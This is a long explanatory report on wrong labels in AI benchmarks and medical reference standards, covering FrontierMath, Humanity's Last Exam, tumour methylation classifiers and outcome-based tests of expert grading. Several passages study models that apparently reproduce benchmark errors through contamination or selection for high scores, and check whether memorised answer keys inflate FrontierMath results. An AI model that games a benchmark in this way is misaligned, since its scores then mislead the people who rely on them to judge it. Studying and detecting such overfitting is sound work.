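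Neither the notice nor the changelog gives the number of AI flags that the human reviewers rejected, which would show how precise the AI-assisted review was. It would also help rule out the possibility that the reviewing model made the same mistake as the models under test and the mathematicians accepted it, in which case the mistake is now in the key and raises scores.

### How the scores moved

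According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), version 2 raised all the models' scores but left their ranking similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) compares one model on both versions, but it is a weaker source, a consultancy's article that relies partly on secondary leaderboards. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and it attributes the jump mainly to correct answers that the old version had marked wrong.

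A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The scores count only the private problems, of which Tier 4 had 48 before the correction and 41 after. GPT-5.5's original score of 35.4% therefore means it passed 17 of the 48. If all 19 faulty problems were private and GPT-5.5 passed none of them, it passed 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%.

| Step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
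| Old version | 17/48 | 35.4% |
| Remove seven faulty problems | 17/41 | 41.5% |
| Correct the other 12, and suppose GPT-5.5 passes 59% of them | about 24/41 | 59% |
| Score reported for version 2 | | 72.5% |

Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems and its results on the others had not changed, its score would have reached only 71%. Luck may explain some of the rise beyond that, since the new score has a standard error of about seven points. The corrected problems may also be easier than the untouched ones, or the two runs may have used different settings.

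Whatever the cause, scores from the two versions are not comparable. Fable 5's new score is 52 points above GPT-5.5's old one, but on the same version the lead is about 15. Even a lead measured on one version can rest on a few problems. Digital Applied describes Fable 5 as clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on Tier 4, by 88% to 78%, but that is a difference of four problems out of 41.

Unnoticed faults had also distorted a forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) started from the 57% of private problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had solved at least once, and estimated that unlimited further attempts by the same models would stop short of 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. But 43% of the problems in these tiers turned out to be faulty, which is more than the 30% that models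 seemed unable to solve. Faulty problems may therefore explain much of the apparent limit on the models.

### Version numbers and re-runs

It is safest to compare scores from models that all answered the same version of a benchmark under the same settings. Settings can affect scores even when the problems stay the same. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath under the original limit on how much text a model could read and write, and 29% under a limit ten times as high. When Epoch AI made the higher limit standard in November 2025, it gave the benchmark a new version number and reran a selection of recent models.

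Running every model again after each correction is expensive. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor argues for small benchmark updates that contain only fixes, so that evaluators need to rerun models only on the tasks that changed. Epoch AI's repairs in January 2026 worked this way. The method requires stored results for each item, because a total score does not show which points to replace. If a developer has withdrawn a model, evaluators can still rescore any saved answers against a corrected key, but they cannot run the model on a repaired question.

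Maintainers can avoid most confusion by giving the reference version with every score, listing the changed items, and keeping the old results online, clearly labeled. If they also report a few models' scores on both versions, readers can see how much of a rise in scores comes from the correction.

### Why expert review missed so much

The early figure of one in 20 was probably based on a narrower definition of error. According to a systems-analysis.ru wiki summary of the benchmark's technical report, the second review covered 35 problems and found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions. Two in 35 is close to one in 20, but counting all eight gives 23%.

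The sample was also small. If eight of 35 random problems are faulty, the true share could plausibly be from about 10 to 40%. The reviewers drew the sample from an early version, too, before mathematicians had finished Tier 4 or many of the other problems. The first estimate and the final 42% therefore conflict less than they seem to, although 42% is at the upper edge of what the sample would suggest.

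The problems are also exceptionally hard to check. A typical one takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers looked at some of them for Besiroglu and colleagues and had no idea how to solve them. Reviewers from other specialties can follow the author's solution line by line, but few will spend days deriving the answer themselves.

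In 2024, models could do little to help find errors in the answer key. None of the six that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's failure was no reason to suspect the key. Once models could solve most of the sound problems, a problem they kept missing stood out. Models had also become useful reviewers. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the tests in a benchmark for AI agents, where each task had received an average of three hours of human review. Claude gave low ratings to the tests for 15 tasks, and a manual check confirmed flaws in 13 of them.

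Epoch AI has since turned to other benchmarks as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced its benchmark auditing initiative in October.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The way Humanity's Last Exam selected questions also favoured faulty ones. It accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, since a model that answers it correctly appears to fail.

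Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter removes 776 sound questions and keeps the other 194 along with all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 13%. This share grows as models improve, reaching 38% if they answer 95% of the sound questions correctly.

Careful review after the filter could have removed many of them, but the instructions did not require reviewers to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

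FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the errors in 2025 when it tested an agent on the chemistry and biology questions. It had experts check the benchmark's answers with its own research tools, and they found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the benchmark and released a smaller set of questions that people and AI had validated.

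The Humanity's Last Exam team responded with its own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. This does not refute the earlier, higher figure, because the two measure different things. A published paper can contradict a correct answer, and experts can disagree about a question on which the literature is divided. Even 18% is large for a benchmark on which small differences between leading models attract attention.

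*HLE-Verified*, the later recheck, classified 1,811 questions as usable, 1,143 of them after revision, and left 28% of the questions as uncertain. A revision can clarify a question or its explanation without changing the final answer, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers.

Keeping the uncertain questions separate is more honest than forcing a verdict, but it leaves a wide range of possible scores on the full exam. If a model answers 60% of the 1,811 usable questions correctly, its score on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. The 60% is a fair summary of the usable questions only. Anyone who reports a score on *HLE-Verified* therefore has to state whether it covers just the unchanged questions or the revised ones too.

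### Errors in copied benchmarks

Correcting one benchmark does not correct the benchmarks that have already copied its items. JudgeBench tests how well models judge other models' answers. Its knowledge questions use answer keys from MMLU-Pro, which inherited some errors from MMLU. JudgeBench's makers had a language model recheck the keys and dropped the items on which it disagreed. Land and Bikel's item response method still flagged 14 of the 97 knowledge questions it could assess.

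Some errors arise during the conversion. Makers of preference benchmarks often label a reply as better based on how they produced it, without checking that it is better. For RM-Bench, the makers took a good reply, inserted factual errors into a copy, and marked the original as correct. They then varied the style of the replies, so in one version a very short correct reply is compared with a detailed flawed one. The label stays the same even if the short reply has lost most of what the user asked for. Land and Bikel's method flagged 15% of the items in the easiest chat version and 32% in the hardest. Some of these flags may reflect the models' bias toward long replies, so we can't attribute the whole rise to wrong labels.

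Builders can limit the spread of errors by checking the source labels before converting them and recording which original item each new item comes from. When somebody corrects an original, maintainers can find its copies. Land and Bikel also recommend repeating the search for suspect items as stronger models arrive. If evaluators publish each model's answers to individual items, maintainers can repeat the search without running any model again.

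### Wrong labels as a test for memorisation

Known wrong labels are still useful after the correction. If a model matches 80% of them on a four-option test, where guessing would match about 25%, it has probably learned something about the benchmark that is unrelated to the subject.

Land and Bikel applied this test to the reward models in their panel. On preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they examined.

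The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public preference datasets, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks, so the training data may have included the wrong labels. The developers may also have chosen data or model versions that did well on the benchmarks, which can fit a model to the benchmarks' labeling patterns without training it on any test item. Land and Bikel can't distinguish between these explanations because the training data is not public. They treat the 78% as a reason to investigate, not proof of contamination. On multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science, reward models did not match wrong labels unusually often.

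Speech recognition allows a stricter test because researchers can change the recording without changing the words. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) examined 11 openly available models on VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament. Its transcripts contain many errors, such as regularly leaving out "thank you, Mr President" at the start of a speech.

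To find such errors, Lebryk and colleagues compared the transcripts with the output of four models and kept only the differences on which all four agreed. This produced 1,113 suspected errors, affecting about 3% of the words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of these suspected errors. When the researchers tested one of the four models, they used only the judgements of the other three.

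The six models with the best official scores had word error rates (roughly, the share of words that differ from the reference transcript) of 5.4 to 5.8%, and they reproduced 18 to 30% of the transcript's errors. Every model with an official word error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of them. The models with the best scores were therefore the most likely to add or omit words where the transcript had wrongly done so.

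The models could often recognise the words correctly. When Lebryk and colleagues cut a recording down to a few words around the error, several models transcribed them accurately. Many models also reproduced fewer errors when a synthetic voice unrelated to the benchmark read the same text. Copies of the benchmark speakers' voices brought the errors back, while copies of voices from parliamentary recordings made in June 2026 often did not. The models seem to have learned to identify this particular set of recordings and follow its transcription habits.

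In another experiment, the researchers added eight seconds of sound to the end of a recording. Adding ordinary conversation to real benchmark recordings made five of the models largely stop reproducing the errors. Adding benchmark audio to the copied voices from 2026 raised the rate of reproduced errors by 4 to 10 percentage points more than adding conversation did.

A test in which Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers gave weaker evidence. The top models still wrote the exact number in up to about 40% of cases, but several models did almost as well on new recordings, so they may have inferred many of the numbers from the rest of the sentence.

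These results don't show how the models learned the habits. In the commonly used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the affected models reproduced slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%), so shared speakers don't explain the effect. Leaked transcripts, or developers who repeatedly chose whichever model version scored best, could still have caused it.

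FrontierMath's old errors could provide an even better test. Its answers are almost impossible to guess, so a model that gave the exact wrong answer from version 1 would either have made the same mistake as the problem's author or have seen the answer key. This matters in practice because OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see many of the problems and solutions. The evidence so far does not point to memorisation. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems held back from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could see. The difference is not statistically significant, and a model that had memorised the solutions would be expected to do better on the second group.

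## When the categories are out of date: the classification of brain tumours

In brain tumour diagnosis, the results of a classifier that reads chemical marks on tumour DNA differed from pathologists' diagnoses often enough to change both individual diagnoses and the official list of tumour types. Correcting a label usually means choosing a better one from the existing list.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a catalogue that gives brain tumours a type and a grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 4 (most aggressive). For most of the catalogue's history, pathologists assigned both by looking at stained tissue under a microscope. They often disagreed, for instance about gliomas, which are tumours that resemble the brain's supporting cells. The 2016 edition added genetic markers for some types, such as mutations in the IDH genes.

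### What DNA methylation records

A methyl group is a small chemical tag that cells attach to DNA, mostly where the letter C comes before a G. The tags leave the genetic sequence unchanged but help determine which genes a cell can use. A nerve cell and a skin cell from the same person therefore have nearly the same sequence but very different methylation patterns.

Cells copy most of the pattern when they divide, so a tumour inherits much of it from the cell in which the cancer began. The tumour also gains and loses tags as it develops. *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports that the inherited part can reveal where a cancer started, even after it has spread and no longer looks like the original tissue. Laboratories can also read the pattern reliably from small or poorly preserved samples, which helps when a surgeon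 can remove only a little tissue.

### Building the classifier

Capper and colleagues measured methylation at several hundred thousand points in the DNA of 2,801 reference samples. They ran a clustering program within each known tumour type and across types that look alike, to find types that split into several groups and groups that cut across types. After several rounds they settled on 82 tumour classes with at least eight samples each. They added nine control classes, for healthy tissue and for samples dominated by inflammation or similar reactions, for a total of 91.

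| How the tumour class relates to the WHO scheme | Classes |
|---|---|
| Same as one WHO type | 29 |
| Subgroup of one WHO type | 29 |
| Merges grades that the WHO separates | 8 |
| Crosses the boundaries between WHO types | 11 |
| No WHO counterpart | 5 |

The first 58 classes translate easily into a WHO label, but the other 24 do not. A mismatch among those 24 may occur because the two schemes divide tumours differently, even if neither side misread the sample.

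The team then trained a random forest, a program made up of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether methylation at one point is above a certain level, and ends in a vote for one of the 91 classes. The trees are trained on different random selections of samples and points, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

A typical winning share of votes is higher for some classes than for others, so the share can't be read as a probability. A second statistical model converts the votes into a calibrated score. Among samples that score about 0.9, roughly one in ten should be in the wrong class. Capper and colleagues accept a match only at 0.9 or above. On the reference samples, a cutoff of 0.836 best balanced missed and false matches, and 0.958 let through no false matches. The team chose a value in between because ordinary hospital samples score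 a little lower than reference samples.

On reference samples held out of training, the classifier picked the wrong class 4.3% of the time, or 1.1% once the team had merged closely related classes into families. Methylation therefore separates the classes well, as expected, because the team had used it to find them. That doesn't show the classes are the right ones, since a program could just as easily learn to separate photos of mushrooms in woods from photos of mushrooms on plates. Capper and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent test set, because no other method can diagnose some of the new classes.

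### The test on new patients

Comparing the classifier with ordinary diagnosis was more informative. The team collected 1,155 new tumours, of which 1,104 had enough usable material. Pathologists diagnosed them with the standard methods of the time, including molecular tests, without seeing the methylation results.

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and pathologist agreed | 838 | 76% |
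| They disagreed, and the team changed the diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
| They disagreed, and the team kept the diagnosis | 10 | 1% |
| No class reached 0.9 | 127 | 12% |

In 171 of the 838 agreements, the classifier also supplied a subgroup that the microscope could not show.

The team re-examined the tissue in the 139 cases of disagreement and ran further molecular tests, including gene sequencing and searches for fused genes. They changed the diagnosis to match the classifier's in 129 cases. They could not resolve the other ten and kept the original diagnosis. The tumour's grade changed in 92 of the 129, going up in 53 and down in 39, so many of the revisions could affect how intensively doctors treat a patient.

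Reviewers sided with the classifier in an impressive 129 of 139 disagreements, but this does not measure its accuracy because nobody re-examined the 838 agreements. Reviewers who know that two methods conflict may also favour the newer one. In a Swedish study of children's tumours, *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, a neuropathologist re-evaluated the conflicting cases blind to guard against this bias. The results still favoured the classifier, though the cases decided in its favour made up only 6% of the 240 tumours.

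The lower rate probably has more to do with the patients than with the blinding. The Swedish study was open to every child diagnosed in the country over four years, while Capper and colleagues had many rare and difficult cases referred by other hospitals. Five outside centres that adopted the classifier changed 12% of 401 diagnoses, but the rate ranged from 6% to 25% between centres.

Some of the 129 original diagnoses were also reasonable under the rules at the time. Several were astrocytomas (a kind of glioma) without an IDH mutation, which the team reclassified as glioblastoma, a grade 4 tumour. The 2016 catalogue still listed such astrocytomas as a category, but the 2021 edition counts them as glioblastomas when they have certain genetic changes, even if they look less aggressive under the microscope.

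### From a cluster to an official diagnosis

One of the five classes with no WHO counterpart was the poorly understood anaplastic pilocytic astrocytoma. Three years later, the WHO added it to its catalogue as high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, or HGAP. *The 2021 WHO Classification of Tumors of the Central Nervous System* (2021) describes an edition that gives molecular tests a larger role while keeping microscopy. But *Pediatric brain tumors*, a review of how pathologists reach a diagnosis, lists HGAP as one of the few types for which methylation is an "essential" criterion. A tumour without a matching methylation profile therefore cannot officially be an HGAP, whatever it looks like under the microscope.

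*Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version of the classifier, version 12.8, with 184 subclasses and a training set of 7,495 samples. Hospitals around the world had run more than 160,000 profiles through the project's website. Many matched none of the original 91 classes, and some of these formed their own clusters, which the team investigated as possible new types.

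Sill and colleagues report that version 12.8 outperforms version 11, the original release. Version 11 scored at least 0.7 on only 82% of 97,213 samples. But they had selected only samples on which version 12.8 scored at least 0.7, so version 11 could not have done better by this measure. The samples also included version 12.8's training data.

### A category defined by its own test

Once a match is part of the definition of HGAP, the classifier can't miss a case. If a pathologist is convinced that a tumour is an HGAP but the classifier finds no match, the pathologist is wrong by definition. We therefore can't learn how sensitive the classifier is to HGAP by comparing its results with official diagnoses.

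The same circularity affects the evidence levels that Sill and colleagues assign to their subclasses. Level *a*, the highest, means that a subclass is identical to a type in the 2021 catalogue. Levels *b* and *c* mostly depend on how much published research describes the group, and level *d* means that the only evidence is a cluster. HGAP has level *a* because it is in the catalogue, but its catalogue entry requires a methylation match.

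The definition also depends on which software a hospital uses. *A High-Grade Glioma, Not Elsewhere Classified in an Older Adult* (Yuen, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 72-year-old man whose tumour had all the features that the WHO lists as desirable for HGAP. One version of the Heidelberg classifier gave HGAP as the best match, with a score of only 0.25. A later version gave pilocytic astrocytoma, a usually benign tumour, with a score of 0.35. Of the ten algorithms in a separate system from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), eight matched the tumour to HGAP, with scores of 0.96 to 0.99, and two matched it to pilocytic astrocytoma.

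The doctors settled on "high-grade glioma, not elsewhere classified". Yuen and colleagues object to methylation as the sole criterion because it leaves out the tissue's appearance and its mutations, which the WHO otherwise tries to combine. Their case also shows why a diagnosis should include details of the software. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* reports that the expert consortium cIMPACT-NOW, whose recommendations feed into the WHO catalogue, advises stating the classifier's version, the score and how close the match was.

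A strict cutoff can also exclude plausible cases. *High-grade astrocytoma with piloid features (HGAP)* (Bender, Perez and colleagues, 2021), published shortly before the 2021 edition came out, described six patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. For three of the tumours, HGAP was the best match and the profiles grouped with those of known HGAPs, but their scores of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.85 fell below the 0.9 cutoff.

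Some circularity is unavoidable because any definition has to rest on some test. Doctors also use the IDH mutation to define the tumours that carry it. A category defined this way is still useful if it predicts something that the defining test did not measure.

### Evidence from outside the classifier

Mutations are one such source of evidence. All six tumours in the Charité series had lost both copies of CDKN2A and CDKN2B, two neighbouring genes that normally restrain cell division. In a series of 144 HGAPs that Yuen and colleagues summarise, 84% had lost CDKN2A, and many had mutations in the same growth-signalling pathway. The classifier doesn't use mutations, so this pattern suggests the cluster reflects real biology. However, other gliomas can have the same changes, so mutations alone can't replace the methylation test.

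A shared mutation can also support a very small cluster. Two of the 127 unmatched tumours in the 2018 trial, both from girls, had similar profiles. Both also had many extra copies of the same short stretch of chromosome 6, which contains the gene PLAGL1. Capper and colleagues found this change in no other tumour they examined. Version 12.8 now has a class for embryonal tumours (tumours that resemble immature tissue) with extra copies of genes from the PLAG family.

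Differences in survival can support a category that has no known mutation. Ependymomas low at the back of the skull have no defining mutation, but *Pediatric brain tumors* reports that methylation divides them into two groups with different outcomes. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation Profiling as Frontline Diagnostics*, a Hong Kong study, found that outcomes differed significantly between methylation subgroups of children's embryonal tumours.

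The German study MNP 2.0 offers a more direct test. It covered over 1,200 children with newly diagnosed tumours, including 96 whose tumours looked like high-grade gliomas under the microscope. Sill and colleagues report that version 12.8 placed 22% of the 96 in lower-grade classes. The study had found that patients whose tumours moved from high to low grade did better over a median follow-up of 2.5 years. Their outcomes are independent of the classifier and are evidence against the original grades, although 2.5 years is a short time for judging slow-growing tumours.

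There is much less evidence for the finest divisions. Sill and colleagues plot survival curves for 15 ependymoma subclasses, but the curves cover only 80 of the study's ependymoma patients, and four of the subclasses have just two patients each. With so few patients, one death can make a subclass look dangerous. The team says most of the new subclasses have no direct clinical implications yet. Eight of its members co-founded a company that sells the classifier, which is another reason to want confirmation from other groups.

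The most useful evidence for a category would be a treatment that works for its tumours but not for those in neighbouring categories. HGAP has no such treatment so far. Yuen and colleagues found no established therapy for it and gave their patient the standard one for glioblastoma. The evidence is stronger for the division by IDH mutation, because it led to a drug. Satgunaseelan, Xian and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of an evolving classification system on diffuse glioma repositories* that regulators recently approved vorasidenib for low-grade gliomas with the mutation.

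In 2025, cIMPACT-NOW turned considerations like these into rules. Hawkins, Aldape and colleagues (2025), in *cIMPACT‐NOW update 10*, require a new tumour type to have a typical clinical picture, including its expected outcome or response to treatment. It must also meet at least two of three conditions:

- a distinct cluster in large-scale molecular data
- a characteristic genetic change
- a typical appearance under the microscope

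A cluster that only reflects where in the brain the tumours grew does not count. At least two independent publications must describe the type, although the rules allow some leeway for very rare tumours.

The consortium applied the rules to 13 proposed types, and none fully qualified. Two qualified for provisional status, and three looked like variants or features of existing types. The other eight fell short, many because they rested on a single study or had little clinical data. The eight included the embryonal tumours with extra PLAG genes, which already had their own class in the software. Six of the classifier company's eight founders helped write the rules, but the rules still exclude any category supported only by a cluster. They apply only to new types, so HGAP did not have to meet them.

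Hawkins, Aldape and colleagues also reject the idea that better technology will uncover a "ground truth" in tumour classification. Finer measurements will always reveal more differences, and someone has to decide which ones justify a separate category. They think research papers favour splitting tumours into more groups, because a new subgroup with a statistically significant difference is easier to publish. Treatment guidelines tend to group tumours together when the same therapy suits them.

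### Sarcomas and confident mistakes

This kind of classifier does not work as well on every cancer as it does on brain tumours. The Heidelberg researchers built a similar tool for sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue. Lyskjær, De Noon and colleagues (2021), in *DNA methylation‐based profiling of bone and soft tissue tumours*, tested it on 986 samples from a specialist British hospital. It reached the 0.9 cutoff on 541 and initially conflicted with the pathologists' diagnosis on 96.

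Evidence settled 50 of those conflicts, supporting the pathologists in 44 and the classifier in six. The other 46 stayed unresolved, usually because there was no sequencing data to rule out the classifier's answer. The classifier could not have been right about 31 of the 96 samples, because it had no class for their tumour types. Among the other 65, the evidence still supported the pathologists more often, in 31 conflicts against six for the classifier, with 28 unresolved.

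The classifier made some clear mistakes. It put 11 osteosarcomas, which are bone cancers, into a general class for undifferentiated sarcomas. Scans showed typical bone tumours, and microscopy showed that they were producing bone. The classifier also labelled five cartilage cancers as osteosarcoma, although each contained a sharply defined area of cartilage.

Of the six diagnoses that the hospital did revise, two were changed to sarcoma types that were undiscovered or not widely recognised when the patients were first diagnosed, so no pathologist could reasonably have given the current label then.

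The pathologists did much better here than in the brain tumour trial, probably because the hospital specialises in sarcomas and its original diagnoses contained fewer errors. When the classifier's developers tested it on samples from several centres, they revised 9% of the diagnoses for which it gave an answer, compared with about 1% in the British study. The classifier may also have performed worse on the hospital's cases, which were more varied than the textbook examples used to train it.

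A high score is especially misleading when the program has no class for the tumour's type. The calibrated score divides the probability among the classes the program knows, leaving little for any other type. Of the 163 samples whose types had no class, 42 (26%) still scored above 0.9. Most went to a closely related class, but related tumours can need different treatment. For example, the program put parosteal osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that is usually low-grade, in the high-grade class.

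Eleven malignant giant cell tumours of bone matched the class for ordinary giant cell tumours, which are benign. Lyskjær and colleagues attribute this to a shared cell of origin and the lack of a separate class for the malignant form. Researchers could tell the two forms apart by methylation when they compared them directly.

The same problem can lead a classifier to identify a tumour where there is none. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, ran two classifiers on samples from 96 children, including ten brain lesions that were not tumours. The NIH classifier labelled three of the ten as low-grade gliomas with scores above 0.9. One was a malformation of blood vessels and the other two were developmental abnormalities. A second look at the tissue confirmed that none was a tumour. Doctors who trusted the score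 could have given these children unnecessary cancer treatment.

### Tumours that fit no category

It is therefore useful for a classifier to be able to leave a tumour unmatched. Capper and colleagues point out that traditional diagnosis puts pathologists under pressure to assign every tumour, even an odd one, to a known type. Their program left 127 tumours unmatched. Many lay at the edges of known classes or well outside them, so some may belong to types that nobody has described yet.

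More testing does not always settle how a tumour should be classified. Satgunaseelan and colleagues in Sydney could not classify five gliomas even after gene sequencing and methylation profiling. The samples were at least 80% tumour cells, so a shortage of tumour tissue was not the reason. A benchmark that forces each of these tumours into one category would penalise a model for returning "no matching category".

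### Old tumour banks

Hospitals and research projects store tumour samples and records for decades, and researchers reuse the labels in new studies. Satgunaseelan and colleagues tested whether those labels were still valid by applying the 2021 rules to 707 gliomas collected since 1993 in the Sydney Brain Tumour Bank, and to four collections that researchers around the world still use.

The oldest collections were the hardest to reclassify. Rembrandt, which dates from 2004 to 2006, recorded only what pathologists saw under the microscope, and all 444 of its eligible tumours need further tests before anyone can assign a current diagnosis and grade. In the Gravendeel collection, published in 2009, 176 of 278 tumours need further tests. But in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a later project with extensive genetic data, 876 of 1,047 gliomas either keep their diagnosis or only need a new name.

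Even updating a tumour's name can require a genetic test. Pathologists now call a "glioblastoma multiforme" a "glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype" if its IDH genes are normal. If it has an IDH mutation, it is a grade 4 astrocytoma, which looks the same under the microscope but which the WHO treats as a separate disease. Among Sydney's cases from before 2007, five tumours originally diagnosed as glioblastomas had enough data to check. Four were still classified as glioblastomas and one was reclassified as an astrocytoma.

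A program that only translates old names into new ones would therefore make mistakes. Two recent attempts to relabel The Cancer Genome Atlas used molecular data, but Satgunaseelan and colleagues criticise them for ignoring the tumour's location and two of the genetic markers in the 2021 rules. An old diagnosis of glioblastoma in someone under 55 now requires extra tests, because other types of high-grade glioma are more likely at that age.

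Outdated diagnoses cause the same problems in training and scoring AI models as wrong labels do. Changes in classification can also shift cancer statistics. Pilocytic astrocytoma used to be coded as malignant and is now coded as borderline, so a count of malignant cases can fall without any change in the patients.

Reclassifying old cases can also make their data more useful. Earlier clinical trials enrolled patients with "primitive neuroectodermal tumours", a category that Hawkins, Aldape and colleagues say turned out to contain several distinct diseases, including high-grade gliomas. The average result of such a trial may not describe any of those diseases well, but researchers who still have the tissue can separate the patients by disease and analyse the results again.

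For 27 of their cases from 2007 to 2016, the Sydney researchers filled in missing information about the original tumour by testing tissue from a later operation, after the tumour had grown back. This works better for the tumour's type than for its grade, because a tumour can become more aggressive between operations.

Satgunaseelan and colleagues recommend that new tumour banks record detailed test results as well as the final diagnosis, so that researchers can reclassify the tumours when the rules change. If a bank kept only the diagnosis and no tissue is left, there may be no way to tell which of today's categories the tumour belongs to.

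## Using later outcomes to test expert grades

Some of the evidence for new brain tumour categories came from how long patients survived. Researchers can test an ordinary expert grade in a similar way, by recording what the expert and the model each concluded about a patient and then checking which conclusion better fits what happened next.

A model trained on radiologists' grades can learn the radiologists' consistent mistakes. If it is trained on outcomes instead, it can pick up signs that the grading scale ignores.

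An expert panel usually applies the same rules to the same image, so it will probably miss whatever the rules miss. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a breast screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists discussed each mammogram that a colleague or the AI had flagged. They recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but 22% of those recalled had cancer.

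The panel was harder to convince when the AI had flagged the case. This may partly explain the 22%, since the radiologists presumably recalled only the most suspicious cases. The other 95% may include many missed cancers or almost none. Finding out requires following the women to see who is later diagnosed, because discussing the same images again can't settle it.

### Knee pain

The founding example concerns osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that damages the joint. Radiologists grade its severity on X-rays from 0 to 4 with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from problems inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure, but many researchers attributed it to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

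Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this with data on 4,172 US patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of these patients, mainly to predict the pain score patients gave each knee. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' readings, which steered it towards medically relevant features. The team tested the network on the other 1,295 patients. For a fair comparison, they also converted each Kellgren–Lawrence grade into a pain prediction.

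| Adjusted for | Remaining gap in pain between Black and other patients (100-point scale) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap between richer and poorer patients than the expert readings did (32% against 16%). Among the patients who also had MRI scans, which give better images than X-rays, the radiologists' MRI scores explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network's reading of the X-rays explained 52%.

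One objection is that pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress and isolation, so a pain score is a poor measure of joint damage. These outside causes alone can't explain the result, because the network's only input was X-rays. However, the network might have inferred a patient's race or weight from the image and predicted more pain for some groups, whatever the cause of their pain.

Pierson and colleagues checked whether the network had only learned which patients tend to report more pain, and their results make this unlikely. The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. Within each group defined by race, income, education or weight, it predicted pain better than the grade did. Among patients who started with equal pain, those with a worse score were more likely to be in severe pain later.

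More than half of the racial gap remained, and it may come from outside the knee or from damage that X-rays don't show. The network also predicted individuals' pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade. The team could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, and counted the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The ethics paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as a new kind of project because it aimed to reduce a health disparity. The study did not follow patients who had surgery because of the network's score, so these data do not show that the additional operations would relieve pain.

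### Blocked arteries

In the most urgent heart attacks, a clot completely blocks an artery that supplies the heart, and doctors have to reopen it quickly. They traditionally look for ST elevation, a raised section in the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Some patients have a blocked artery without meeting this criterion, and Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* that they have a higher risk of death and serious complications.

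Developers have therefore trained models to detect the blockage itself. Doctors check the answer with angiography, injecting dye and X-raying the arteries. The result usually arrives within hours or days and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG.

Two large comparisons are *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* and *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence*. The second is an August 2026 study of patients with chest pain in Swedish emergency departments.

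| Test group | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, 2,263 ECGs | AI model | 80.6% | 93.7% |
| | ECG experts | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| | Traditional criterion | 32.5% | 97.7% |
| Sweden, 24,511 patients | AI model | 52% | 99% |
| | Traditional criterion | 23% | 98% |

In the international test, the model found 235 more of the 489 blockages than the traditional criterion did, but raised 70 more false alarms. In Sweden, it found more blockages and raised fewer false alarms. About half of its alarms were correct, compared with one in six for the traditional criterion.

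Both methods found a smaller share of the blockages in Sweden. One likely reason is that the study left out patients whom ambulances took straight to a coronary care unit, who probably included many of the clearest cases. The Swedish reference combined angiography with expert judgement. Doctors don't order an angiogram for everyone with chest pain, so the reference may have missed some blockages, and the true sensitivity of both methods may be lower than measured.

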